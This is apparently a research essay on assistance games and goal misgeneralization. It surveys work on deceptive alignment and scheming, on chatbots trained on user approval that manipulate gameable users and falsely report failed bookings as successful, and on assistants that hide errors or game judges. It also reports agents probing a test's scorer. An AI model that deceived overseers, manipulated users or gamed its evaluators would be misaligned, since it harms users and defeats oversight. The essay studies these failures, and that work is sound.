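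Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with varied experts, including some who make errors and some with different objectives, so that the agent learns whose behaviour to use. This method would need adapting for an assistance game, because an assistant should still serve a person who has a different goal. The simulated people would instead have to misjudge how to reach their own goals, while the reward still depended on those goals.

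### Asking for help when the goal fails

An agent with the wrong goal would do less harm if it asked for help before pursuing that goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an agent trained on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The researchers trained the agent with a fixed reward and added the option of asking for help only afterwards. When it asked, a second agent that had trained with coins in varied places chose the first agent's next action.

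The researchers tried five ways of deciding when to ask for help, all based on how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Help improved the agent's score with every method, but the agent usually asked only after it had reached the far wall, and rarely when it came to the coin. One likely reason is that training levels had ended at the wall, so a level that continued there was unfamiliar. A coin in the middle of the level was also unfamiliar, but it did little to make the agent uncertain about what to do next. Asking at random times worked better than all five methods, probably because it brought help earlier.

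Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers in the test levels to decide when to ask for help. A controller given the game's images asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A controller given only the original agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. They took this as evidence that the original agent's network didn't represent the coin at all. If so, no measure of uncertainty based on that network could have detected that the agent was running past the coin.

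Woodward and colleagues' assistants, by contrast, learned to ask before they acted, because they often needed the answer to earn reward. This favours training with hidden goals, though the two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly. Asking can also become a misplaced habit. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknown values that it had to ask about. When a new problem had no unknowns, the model still tended to ask a pointless question first, such as "What's 6?"

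The CoinRun result also suggests a more basic advantage of varied goals. An agent that can earn full reward by running to the right gains little from representing the coin. If the person might want the coin, a key or a gem, the assistant has to represent all three, whether it infers the person's choice or gets it from a label. But it could still ignore an object that nobody wanted during training, and would then have no reason to ask about it when someone did want it.

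## Which goal is simplest for a network to learn

In the four-object game without boxes, an assistant that seeks thanks and an assistant that serves the person both score 0.826, so reward alone can't determine which one training produces. The theorems of Abdel Sadek and colleagues show which policies could pass training, but not how likely each one is. The outcome then depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to reach some solutions more often than others that fit the data equally well.

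### Simple for a particular network

When several functions fit the training data, networks tend to learn a simple one, which is called simplicity bias. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) traces this bias to several sources. Designers often penalize large weights or make parts of a network share weights, which favours simple solutions. Some architectures favour them even without a penalty. A network of limited size also has to compress what it learns. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) adds that a solution using fewer parameters leaves more of them free to improve the score in other ways.

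A goal can be called "simple" if a short computer program can specify it, or if a network can represent it with few parameters. Carlsmith prefers to count parameters, because program length depends on the choice of programming language. He also warns against using "simple" to mean "likely", because that would make the claim that training favours simple goals empty.

A goal that is short to state in English may be hard for a network to learn. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the upper right corner" are about equally short, but a mouse can head up and to the right without recognizing cheese at all. If the network had already learned to recognize cheese for another task, the difference would be much smaller. The relevant quantity is therefore a conditional complexity,

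$$K(\text{goal} \mid \text{what the network already represents}),$$

which measures how much the network has to add to what it already has.

A bias toward fast computation can also favour a proxy goal, even when the intended goal is short to describe. Hubinger and colleagues observe that people care directly about food and pain, although evolution selected them for passing on their genes. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. Caring about pain gets nearly the same result with far less computation.

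### Three ways to score well

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with learned optimizers, networks that search among possible actions or plans for those that score highly on some internal objective. They argue that varied tasks make such networks more likely, and illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose training can do $P$ bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of candidate behaviours, and has to cover $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. A network that does $x$ bits of selection for itself costs training $f(x)$ bits to produce. The total selection applied to each situation is

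$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

For illustration, suppose $P$ is 1,000 bits, and a network that searches uses 200 of them to add 20 bits of its own selection in each kind of situation. With 4 kinds of situation, fixed habits get 250 bits each, while the searching network gets 220 for each kind. With 100 kinds, fixed habits get 10 bits each and the searching network gets 28. By this reasoning, training with many different goals, whether open or hidden, is more likely than training on a fixed reward to produce an assistant that plans. Having to predict people may add to the effect, since people plan and a network could reuse the machinery that models their planning. An assistant that plans would also pursue a wrong goal more capably if it learned one.

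Hubinger and colleagues expect that a learned optimizer with enough training on varied tasks will act on the training objective in one of three ways. In internalization, training adjusts the internal objective until it matches the training objective. In corrigible alignment, the system learns about the training objective as part of its model of the world, and its internal objective points to what it has learned. In deceptive alignment, the system also models the training objective, but it keeps a different goal and complies so that training won't change that goal.

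In the fixed-reward version of the four-object game, training can build in "fetch red", but this doesn't work when the wanted object varies. A designer also couldn't build in one house for the Minecraft-like world of Laidlaw and colleagues, because picking one house out of about $10^{400}$ takes roughly 1,330 bits and the next person would want a different house. "Build whatever house this person is building" is equally short however many houses there are, because the person's behaviour supplies the rest. Hubinger and colleagues make the general point that a pointer can have a shorter description than a built-in objective, since the system gets part of the information from its surroundings. Varied goals therefore favour some kind of pointer. It can point to a label in the assistant's input if the goal is open, but a hidden goal has no such label.

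Carlsmith doubts that the difference between built-in goals and pointers is clear. A system that seeks gold coins has a concept of gold coins in its model of the world, so its goal could also be called a pointer. Evan Hubinger told him that he expects nearly all learned goals to be pointers and includes the built-in kind mainly for teaching. If Hubinger is right, "fetch red" and "fetch what the person wants" point to different things but work in the same way. The important question in an assistance game is then which concept the assistant's goal points to. Even corrigible alignment, as Hubinger and colleagues define it, ties the system only to the training objective, which may not be what its designers intended.

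Deceptive alignment has stricter requirements. The system's goal must extend beyond the current episode, and the system must know what training selects for and expect that the threat of being changed will end. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained for two episodes to reach corner A and then deployed for three, but wants to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B during training, training changes its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it can go to B in all three deployment episodes.

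An assistant trained only on the four-object game would have no way of learning that it was in training, but a far more capable assistant might meet all three conditions. Hubinger and colleagues think that a system which meets them and has a good model of the training objective is likely to become deceptive. Such a system would already score well, so training would do little to give it a pointer to that objective. An assistance game might help here because a network would benefit from modeling people's goals early, perhaps long before it could understand training, so a pointer to those goals could form first. It is an open question whether that pointer would survive once the network understood training.

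### What the pointer picks out

An assistant could learn to pursue the person's goal, the person's reaction or the recorded score, and training may not separate these. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent is rewarded for light. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button both press it as often as they can. The delay shows that the reward is for light, but training selects agents by their behavior, and these two behave the same way. Similarly, even if the reward in the four-object game arrived before the person said thank you, training would still not distinguish the thanks-seeker from the honest assistant.

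The recorded score is the least likely of the three goals for a small network to learn, since Cotra's argument that varied training favours score-seeking applies to models that understand how they are trained. The person's reaction is more likely, because the assistant can hear thanks but never sees the score or $\theta$. "Thank you" also sounds the same whether the person wanted the red object or the blue one, so a network can learn to recognize it without modelling what people want. Hubinger and colleagues argue that an objective is especially hard to represent when the input contains little easily inferred information about it. Early humans, for example, could feel pain but had no way to discover genes.

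The order in which a network learns may also favour approval as the goal it learns. Training improves a network in small steps, and a new component helps only if the components it depends on already work. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that a system might first become good at pursuing proxies and only later, if at all, become aligned with the training objective.

However, thanks arrive after the assistant has chosen an object. To seek them, it has to predict them. For a sequence of steps $h$ and an object $c$, the probability of thanks is

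$$P(T = 1 \mid h, c) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid h)\, P(T = 1 \mid \theta, c).$$

The first factor is an estimate of the person's goal, which an honest assistant that serves the person also needs. The second is a model of how people react, which the honest assistant doesn't need. That model was very simple in training, where people gave thanks only for the right object. If networks worked through the calculation this way, honesty would be slightly simpler than seeking thanks.

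A network could count the steps toward each object and fetch the one with the highest count, without representing either a goal or thanks. Nothing inside such a network would make it honest or thanks-seeking, and its response to a gift-wrapped box would depend on how the counting rule happened to generalize. The argument from prediction is therefore strongest for networks that explicitly model people.

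Designers can influence which concepts a network has available. Training AssistanceZero's goal head directly encourages its network to represent the person's goal. If the person's actions included thanks, training the head that predicts those actions would directly encourage the network to represent approval as well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a similar design, in which a hand-written search uses a learned prediction of the objective. They caution that training would still not fully determine that prediction in situations outside the training set.

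Language models start with many more concepts than a network trained from scratch. Carlsmith argues that GPT-4 plausibly represents ideas such as honesty, helpfulness and reward. He supposes that a model with a trillion parameters has at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity, encoded in at most 1% of its parameters. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the total. He estimates this from the model's size rather than by measuring what it represents. If the estimate is roughly right, a language model may already represent what a user wants before anyone trains it as an assistant. It would probably also represent what the user would like to hear, so approval would lose most of the advantage it has from being directly observed.

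The network would still have to connect one of these concepts to its behaviour. Carlsmith considers a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with pleasure at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic ideal of wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing down the position of pleasure takes 4 bits and that of wabi-sabi takes 17, although nobody knows whether networks store concepts this way. He calculates that a pointer to one of $2^{50}$ concepts would need at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, this is a tiny part of a trillion-parameter network, so he expects differences in simplicity between goals to matter little.

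Carlsmith's conclusion depends on how training favours simplicity. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters, saving 13 of them is trivial. But if each extra bit halved the probability that training would find a goal, a 13-bit difference would make the simpler goal about 8,000 times as likely. Such a bias would matter most between two goals that earn the same reward. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way, and nobody seems to have measured the difference in complexity between pointing to a person's goal and pointing to their approval.

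### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers try to predict what training will produce by counting the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of the argument, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, an X is much more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith applies this reasoning to schemers, systems that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. If training rewards gold coins, a system that seeks coins for their own sake needs a fairly specific goal to score well, while a schemer could want paperclips, staples or almost anything else over the long term and still collect the coins. More goals therefore lead to scheming than to seeking coins for their own sake.

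Carlsmith does not fully accept that scheming is more likely just because more goals lead to it. If Bob lives near ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican one, he may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Training may likewise favor a class of systems that has few members. Even if there were $2^{100}$ scheming goals for every other goal, training that ruled out half of the remaining goals at each step would need only 100 extra steps to overcome those odds. He relies instead on a "hazy" counting argument that scheming deserves substantial weight because many routes lead to it and no strong reason rules it out. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for advanced, goal-directed systems that are trained with standard methods and understand their own situation.

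Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet the network generalized. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately produced image classifiers that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where chance was 50%. Classifiers trained normally scored 98.5%, even though these bad solutions were nearby.

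Belrose and Pope conclude that one can't learn anything from counting goals without knowing which solutions training favours. They object that treating every possibility as equally likely gives different answers depending on how one divides them up. They make the same objection to the hazy version of the counting argument, and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

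In the four-object game, counting the policies that fit each goal reveals little about which goal a network will learn. Suppose an assistant trained without gift-wrapped boxes enters a room that has one. It can see any of 64 sequences of steps and respond to each with one of four objects or the box, so there are $5^{64}$, or about $5 \times 10^{44}$, possible policies for such rooms. Only one of these is the thanks-seeker's policy. About $3 \times 10^{11}$ always fetch a most probable object, as an honest assistant would, because when three objects tie for most probable, it can fetch any of them. If every policy were equally likely, honesty would be hundreds of billions of times as likely as thanks-seeking merely because of these ties. But both would be vanishingly unlikely compared with policies that follow no discernible goal, which would show incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization.

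A commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defends a corrected counting argument that gives simpler goals more weight. A simple specification leaves many details open, so more settings of the network implement it. This version predicts that networks will generalize, but it can still predict that most of the likely goals are ones people don't want. Another commenter asks what counting adds if simplicity already explains which goals are likely, and cites CoinRun, where moving the coin in a small share of levels corrected the agent. A huge number of strange policies would also have fitted those levels, but training didn't produce them. The first commenter replies that the CoinRun agents were far too limited to scheme, while a capable schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal.

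This last point matters for deceptive alignment but much less for overseer-pleasing, which needs no long-term plan. A network that could learn either a person's goal or their approval is choosing between two specific concepts, so the number of paperclip-like goals is irrelevant. Belrose and Pope also doubt that there is always a fact about which goal a system really has. They give the example of a frog that snaps at flies, which could also be described as snapping at small black dots. On their view, a system that behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet has the right goal for all practical purposes. If they are right, experiments could distinguish thanks-seeking from honesty by testing how the system behaves beside the box.

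### What maze agents came to prefer

Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents that provide some of the best evidence on which goals networks learn when several fit their training. Twelve agents trained on a single object, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, and the other 96 also trained on a second object. The tests used 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes.

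The scores that summarize an agent's preferences predict its choices through the formula

$$P(\text{reach } A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}.$$

This model only works if preferences are consistent. No set of scores could fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. The success rate of about 90% comes from a larger set of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze, and excludes near-ties. Such consistency suggests that networks are strongly biased toward behaviour that looks goal-directed. An assistant that has learned the wrong goal may therefore pursue it quite reliably in new situations.

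The general preference for shape over colour did not hold for every object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red things, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well for both agents, so the difference came from how easily the network picked up each feature. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

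Brown and Young also built a model of how these preferences form. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the object is valuable enough for the agent to pursue it reliably. More salient features gain more value. Suppose, for simplicity, that colour and shape are equally salient, all values start at zero, and training continues until the goal object is worth 1.

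| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.50 when training on it begins, because it is red. Further training adds the remaining 0.50, split equally between red and cross. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. The simplified model reproduces what the researchers saw in the real agents, where early preferences persisted and a shared feature grew stronger while the new feature gained less.

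An assistant might similarly come to value both serving the person and being thanked. In this kind of model, features that always occur together share the value in proportion to the square of their salience. If thanks were twice as salient as fetching the right object, thanks would be worth 0.8 and the right object 0.2. A gift-wrapped box that earns thanks with probability 0.9 would be worth 0.72. The assistant would hand over the box only when the person's three steps went toward three different objects, and it would still deliver the right object 78% of the time. If thanks were five times as salient, the box would be worth about 0.87. The assistant would fetch an object only when all three steps went toward it, so it would deliver the right one 34% of the time. Two assistants with identical training scores could therefore differ greatly in how badly they misgeneralize. Carlsmith also expects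 that real systems may have mixed goals.

Training order could also matter. Suppose an assistant first trains with people who never react, and learns to value fetching the right object at 1. If people later start thanking it, thanks gain no value because the right object already has the full value. If people instead thank the assistant from the start and stop later, the right object and thanks each gain a value of 0.5 at first when they are equally salient, and thanks keep that value after people stop reacting. It may therefore help to train assistants without visible approval before adding it. Researchers could test this with little compute in a game as small as this one.

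The evidence that the order of training goals matters is mixed. Brown and Young found strong effects when the two goals shared a feature, but none when they didn't. Their full model predicted the agents' choices with an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random prediction. A version without training order did almost as well, at 0.153, while a version using only the last goal did clearly worse, at 0.204. Across their agents, which goals appeared in training mattered much more than their order.

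All of these agents navigated small mazes toward visible objects, with no partner and no hidden goal. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Image-recognition networks of this kind already tend to favour shape, so the result about shape may not apply to other networks. The analogy with assistants is also limited because colour and shape are both visible, whereas an assistant has to infer a person's goal. That goal may be much less salient than a spoken "thank you". If so, approval could have a larger advantage in an assistance game than colour or shape had in these mazes, unless earlier training had taught the network to represent what people want.

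## Language models trained on users' goals or users' approval

A language model may already represent both what users want and what they like to hear, so later training could teach it to act on either. In one experiment, a model rewarded for the approval of many simulated users learned to identify those whose approval it could win with bad advice.

### A few users who reward bad advice

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. They trained it further in four settings. Users talked about personal problems such as drug use, asked it to book tickets and tables, asked whether to try something harmful, or raised political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies.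 In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.

When harmful replies could get better feedback from all the simulated users, the chatbot learned to give such replies within a few rounds. In the booking setting, the software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, suggest the trip was a bad idea, or carry on as if nothing had happened. In another setting, it encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medicine that prevents organ rejection.

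Real users are unlikely to all reward replies like these, so the researchers made only some of the users in the personal-problems setting "gameable", meaning they approved of harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history and character. When only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to give harmful replies to them and appropriate ones to everyone else. In one test, a chef called Mateo said he had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the chatbot praised him for admitting the harm and offered to look for the causes. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame.

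A calculation with invented approval rates shows why such a small group can matter.

| Policy | Approval from ordinary users (98%) | Approval from gameable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.790 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.116 |
| Harmful encouragement for gameable users only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

Targeting raises average reward by only 0.012, but it loses no reward with ordinary users as long as the model can tell the two groups apart from the notes. Training can be sensitive to rare cases whether or not the reward in those cases is correct. In CoinRun, the rare exceptions corrected the agent because the reward in them was correct, but here they rewarded harm.

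Because its users varied, the chatbot had to infer what kind of person it was talking to in order to get the most approval, and the approval reward encouraged it to use that inference against some of them. This is misspecification, because training rewarded the harmful replies. A true-goal reward would have scored them badly, so the experiment applies to assistance games only by analogy. But it shows that a language model can learn to treat a small minority of users differently. If an assistant learned to seek thanks under a true-goal reward, it could use the same skill after training to find the people who would thank it for an empty box.

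Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater. An assistance game removes this protection because the assistant has to learn about a person to find out what they want, and some of what it learns may show how to please them without helping. A model may not need detailed notes about people to target them. Further tests, in which half the users were gameable, suggested that a model could learn to do so from small differences in users' opening messages, or from their second message alone, though in some of these tests it had slightly more trouble telling gameable users from the others.

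Ordinary tests could easily miss such behaviour. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users did not differ from the original at all on these tests. Reading a model's reasoning may not establish what it is pursuing either. When the researchers let their models reason in private, some of the reasoning looked like deliberate manipulation, but most of it was distorted towards justifying whatever training had rewarded.

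The harmful behaviour also carried over consistently to new topics within a setting, and often to other settings. The chatbots had therefore learned something broader than a set of stock replies. This could be a goal of winning approval, but it could also be a general readiness to give harmful answers.

### Scoring the task instead of the reply

Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed a way to train language models in assistance games, though they have not tested it. The designer collects many written descriptions of tasks that people might want done. In each episode, a language model receives one of these descriptions and plays a user who wants that task done. The assistant doesn't see the description. The two exchange messages until the user ends the conversation. Another language model, the judge, then reads the description and decides whether the assistant completed the task. For a programming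 assistant, a set of tests can replace both the description and the judge.

Suppose a user wants a table at a particular restaurant on Friday, and the booking system is down. Under an approval reward, a model that falsely claims success earns a good rating, because the user learns the truth only later. The proposed reward removes this incentive, because it counts the task as incomplete whatever the user believes. The model also earns nothing by talking the user out of the booking.

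However, a judge that scores only completed tasks would also give nothing to an assistant that admitted the failure and stopped. Honesty would score higher than lying only if it helped complete the task, for example if the user then accepted a table at another restaurant, or if the task description included being told about problems. Scoring the true task stops training from rewarding the lie, but designers may still have to write truthfulness into the goal or build tasks in which telling the truth helps.

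Laidlaw and colleagues note that human feedback training for language models usually compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. A clarifying question then scores well only if the rater likes it as a reply. The proposed game plays out the whole conversation, so the assistant can be rewarded later for a question that helps it complete the right task. If a request fits two tasks equally well, an assistant that guesses completes the right one half the time, while an assistant that asks first can complete it almost every time.

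All of this requires the judge to know what happened. A judge that read only the messages might believe the restaurant had confirmed the table, so it would need the booking system's records as well. Hidden tests are stronger in this respect because they run the program. If the user can't see some of the tests, the assistant has reason to fix bugs the user would never have noticed.

### Habits of the judge and the simulated user

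A judge that is usually right can still reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose assistants fail at 30% of tasks, and the judge wrongly passes 5% of the failures when the assistant claims success but only 1% when it admits the problem. Claiming success after every failure then gains

$$0.30 \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 0.012,$$

exactly as much as targeting gained in the table above. If training is sensitive enough to pick up a difference of that size, it may teach the assistant to overclaim. This would again be misspecification, because the judge's mistakes are part of the reward.

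Goal misgeneralization could occur even if the judge made no mistakes in training. Getting the judge's approval would then earn the same reward as completing the task in every episode, just as thanks earned the same reward as the right object in the four-object game. The two goals would lead to different behavior only when the assistant met a judge, or a customer, that it could fool.

Williams and colleagues provide some evidence of how a judge's weaknesses affect training. They had GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judge conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. In the booking setting, this could stop the chatbot from lying, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking software failed, the chatbot agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested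 trying a shorter film first. The judge recognised openly harmful replies in the personal and political conversations more reliably than subtle ones like this. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't help much either, even when it made up 75% of the data.

That judge had a more limited role than the one Laidlaw and colleagues propose. It could veto conversations, but user approval still determined which of the rest counted as good. A judge that scored the task itself would not have rewarded the chatbot for discouraging the festival-goer. But the experiment suggests that if another part of the reward favours a bad behaviour, training can produce the versions of it that a judge tends to miss.

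The simulated user can have habits too. A language model playing the user may explain its task unusually clearly, remain patient through any number of questions, and never change its mind. An assistant fitted to these habits might serve real people badly. Williams and colleagues found Llama-3-8B-Instruct too unrealistic as a user in the advice setting and replaced it with GPT-4o-mini. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training the simulated user on real conversations, which should make it behave more like a real person. To find out what an assistant had learned, researchers would need to change the user, the judge and the kind of task separately, since a habit fitted to one of them might persist when the others change.

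Recent models have also tried to find out how tests score them. In a June 2026 post, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in ways aimed at scoring well. In August it reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI has not published how it trained these systems in detail, and nothing public suggests that it used assistance games. The reports therefore cannot show what such games would teach, but designers who rely on a hidden judge should expect capable assistants to investigate it.

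### When people see only part of what happens

The hidden booking error illustrates a general problem with approval. People judge what they can see, and an assistant often affects what they can see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what reinforcement learning from human feedback does in such cases.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ really earns, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average reward that the person believes it earns, judging from what they see. The person overrates some episodes and underrates others. If $E^+(\pi)$ is the average amount of overrating and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount of underrating, then

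$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

Training on the person's feedback favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose this policy isn't truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best to the person. The favoured policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger. The person must therefore overrate the favoured policy more, underrate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call greater overrating deceptive inflation. They call reduced underrating overjustification, because the assistant gives up real reward to avoid looking worse than it is. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much work they did last week, leaving no time to plan the next steps. The theorem assumes that what happens fully determines what the person sees.

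Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide the error messages. With invented numbers, suppose the installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 5. A failure that the person can see is worth −4, and a hidden one is worth −6, because the person discovers it later. Installing openly is then worth 0.5 on average, and hiding errors is worth −0.5. When the log is empty, however, the person thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which would be worth 0. A hidden failure therefore looks like −0.6, and the policy of hiding errors appears to be worth

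$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = 2.2.$$

Feedback from this person would train the assistant to hide its errors unless the person thought the chance of a hidden failure was above two thirds.

A designer could try to correct for what people can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small cases where ordinary feedback training had chosen the wrong policy. When they built the person's beliefs into the learning process, it found the best policy in three cases, although they attributed one success to luck. But some differences don't affect the feedback. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors, so no amount of feedback reveals how much the person minds the hiding. Goal inference in an assistance game has a similar limit, because people's reactions to two outcomes they can't tell apart can't show which one they prefer.

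The incentives change when the assistant's reward depends on the true goal. In an example from *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024), an assistant tries to install software and succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without error messages, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so the person does better to give up and earn 0. If the assistant turns on the error log, the person can tell whether the software works and run the experiment only when it does, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant reveals its failures because the person's mistakes would lower its own reward.

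But even a perfect assistant sometimes keeps information from people. Emmons and colleagues say an action interferes with observation if another action would have the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but tell the person more. They found three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

| Situation | What the assistant does | Why this can help | What removes the need |
|---|---|---|---|
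| Only the assistant knows which software versions will work | Leaves the others off the list | The person picks one that works | The assistant can tell the person which versions work |
| The assistant doesn't know which type of computer the person prefers | Makes one computer look like a different type | The person's choice reveals the preference | Each can tell the other what they know |
| The person makes more mistakes when options are close in value | Shows a summary instead of the full manual | The person chooses better on average | The person chooses without mistakes |

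In the third case, one of two command options is worth nothing, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The person picks an option with probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$, so they make more mistakes when the values are close. With the full manual, they pick the worthless option 27% of the time when the other is worth 1. With a summary that says only which option is better, they treat that option as worth its average, 4, and pick the worthless one less than 2% of the time. The option they pick is worth 3.93 on average with the summary, compared with 3.86 with the manual.

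To an observer, shortening a list of software versions may look much like hiding an error. Emmons and colleagues avoid calling interference deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. If the person knows that the assistant leaves out exactly the versions that won't work, the shorter list is more informative than the full one. A person who doesn't know this may conclude that the missing versions don't exist. Interference serves the person when it leads to better results by their own standards, and it is easier to defend when they know the rule behind it. It resembles overseer-pleasing when the assistant leaves out whatever would disappoint them. Showing someone a false choice of computers to learn their preference is harder to judge, since it may serve their goal while exploiting their trust.

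Giving the assistant an easy way to explain itself could help separate these motives. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference of the kind in the first row. An assistant that served the person could then leave the full list in place and say which versions work. An assistant that sought approval would still have a reason to hide a failed installation, because hearing about the failure would displease the person. This test isn't conclusive, because the theorem doesn't imply that training will find a policy pair without interference, and the researchers expect interference to matter in practice because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

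How much an assistant hides also depends on how competent it thinks the person is. In a simulation, a person chose among five products. Only the person could see one quality of each product, and the assistant could see a second quality for two of them. When the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid as many products as it could, in effect making the choice itself. When the person was more competent, hiding too many products lost useful information. An assistant trained with careless simulated users could therefore learn to narrow the choices of people who would have chosen well. If it kept doing so after it could tell that they were competent, it would have learned to control choices rather than to serve the person making them.

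### Helping without inferring a goal

Some researchers train assistants to help without working out what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) rewards an assistant for increasing the person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions affect what happens later. The measure is the mutual information

$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s),$$

the amount that the person's action $a^H$ in the current state $s$ reveals about a future state $s^+$.

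Suppose the objects in the four-object game are behind four doors, and the person is equally likely to choose any door. If every door opens, the choice determines which of four equally likely outcomes follows, so it carries 2 bits of information about the outcome. If two doors are locked, choosing either one has the same result, which is that the person gets no object, and the information falls to 1.5 bits. An assistant can therefore increase empowerment by unlocking the doors, without knowing which object the person wants. Being thanked doesn't increase the assistant's reward, because the reward doesn't depend on approval.

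The paper tested such assistants in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the empowerment assistant scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. It also did best in two other kitchens, by smaller margins. A theorem links greater empowerment to a higher guaranteed average reward for the person, but it assumes that people can eventually reach any state and that their goals are spread evenly over all possible states, whereas real goals are much more concentrated.

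Rewarding an assistant for empowering people also introduces proxies for helping them. In one kitchen, a pot was nearly full, but the assistant followed the cook's lead and started filling an empty one, because this gave the cook's actions more influence. Such an assistant might keep options open for people who would rather settle on one. The paper gives the example of a couple whose choice of holidays narrows when they have a child, and notes that an assistant should not discourage them from having one. It also warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations could increase its score without helping. Keeping unwanted options open and raising the score in this way would both be cases of misspecification.

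In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to programming assistants. They reason that someone writing predictable code has little influence over what comes next, so an assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the person has a real decision to make. Their method picks a starting point in code that people have written and uses a language model to estimate how likely the following text is. It then trains the assistant to suggest the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. The first three have a combined probability of 0.77, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.38, so the assistant learns to suggest three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

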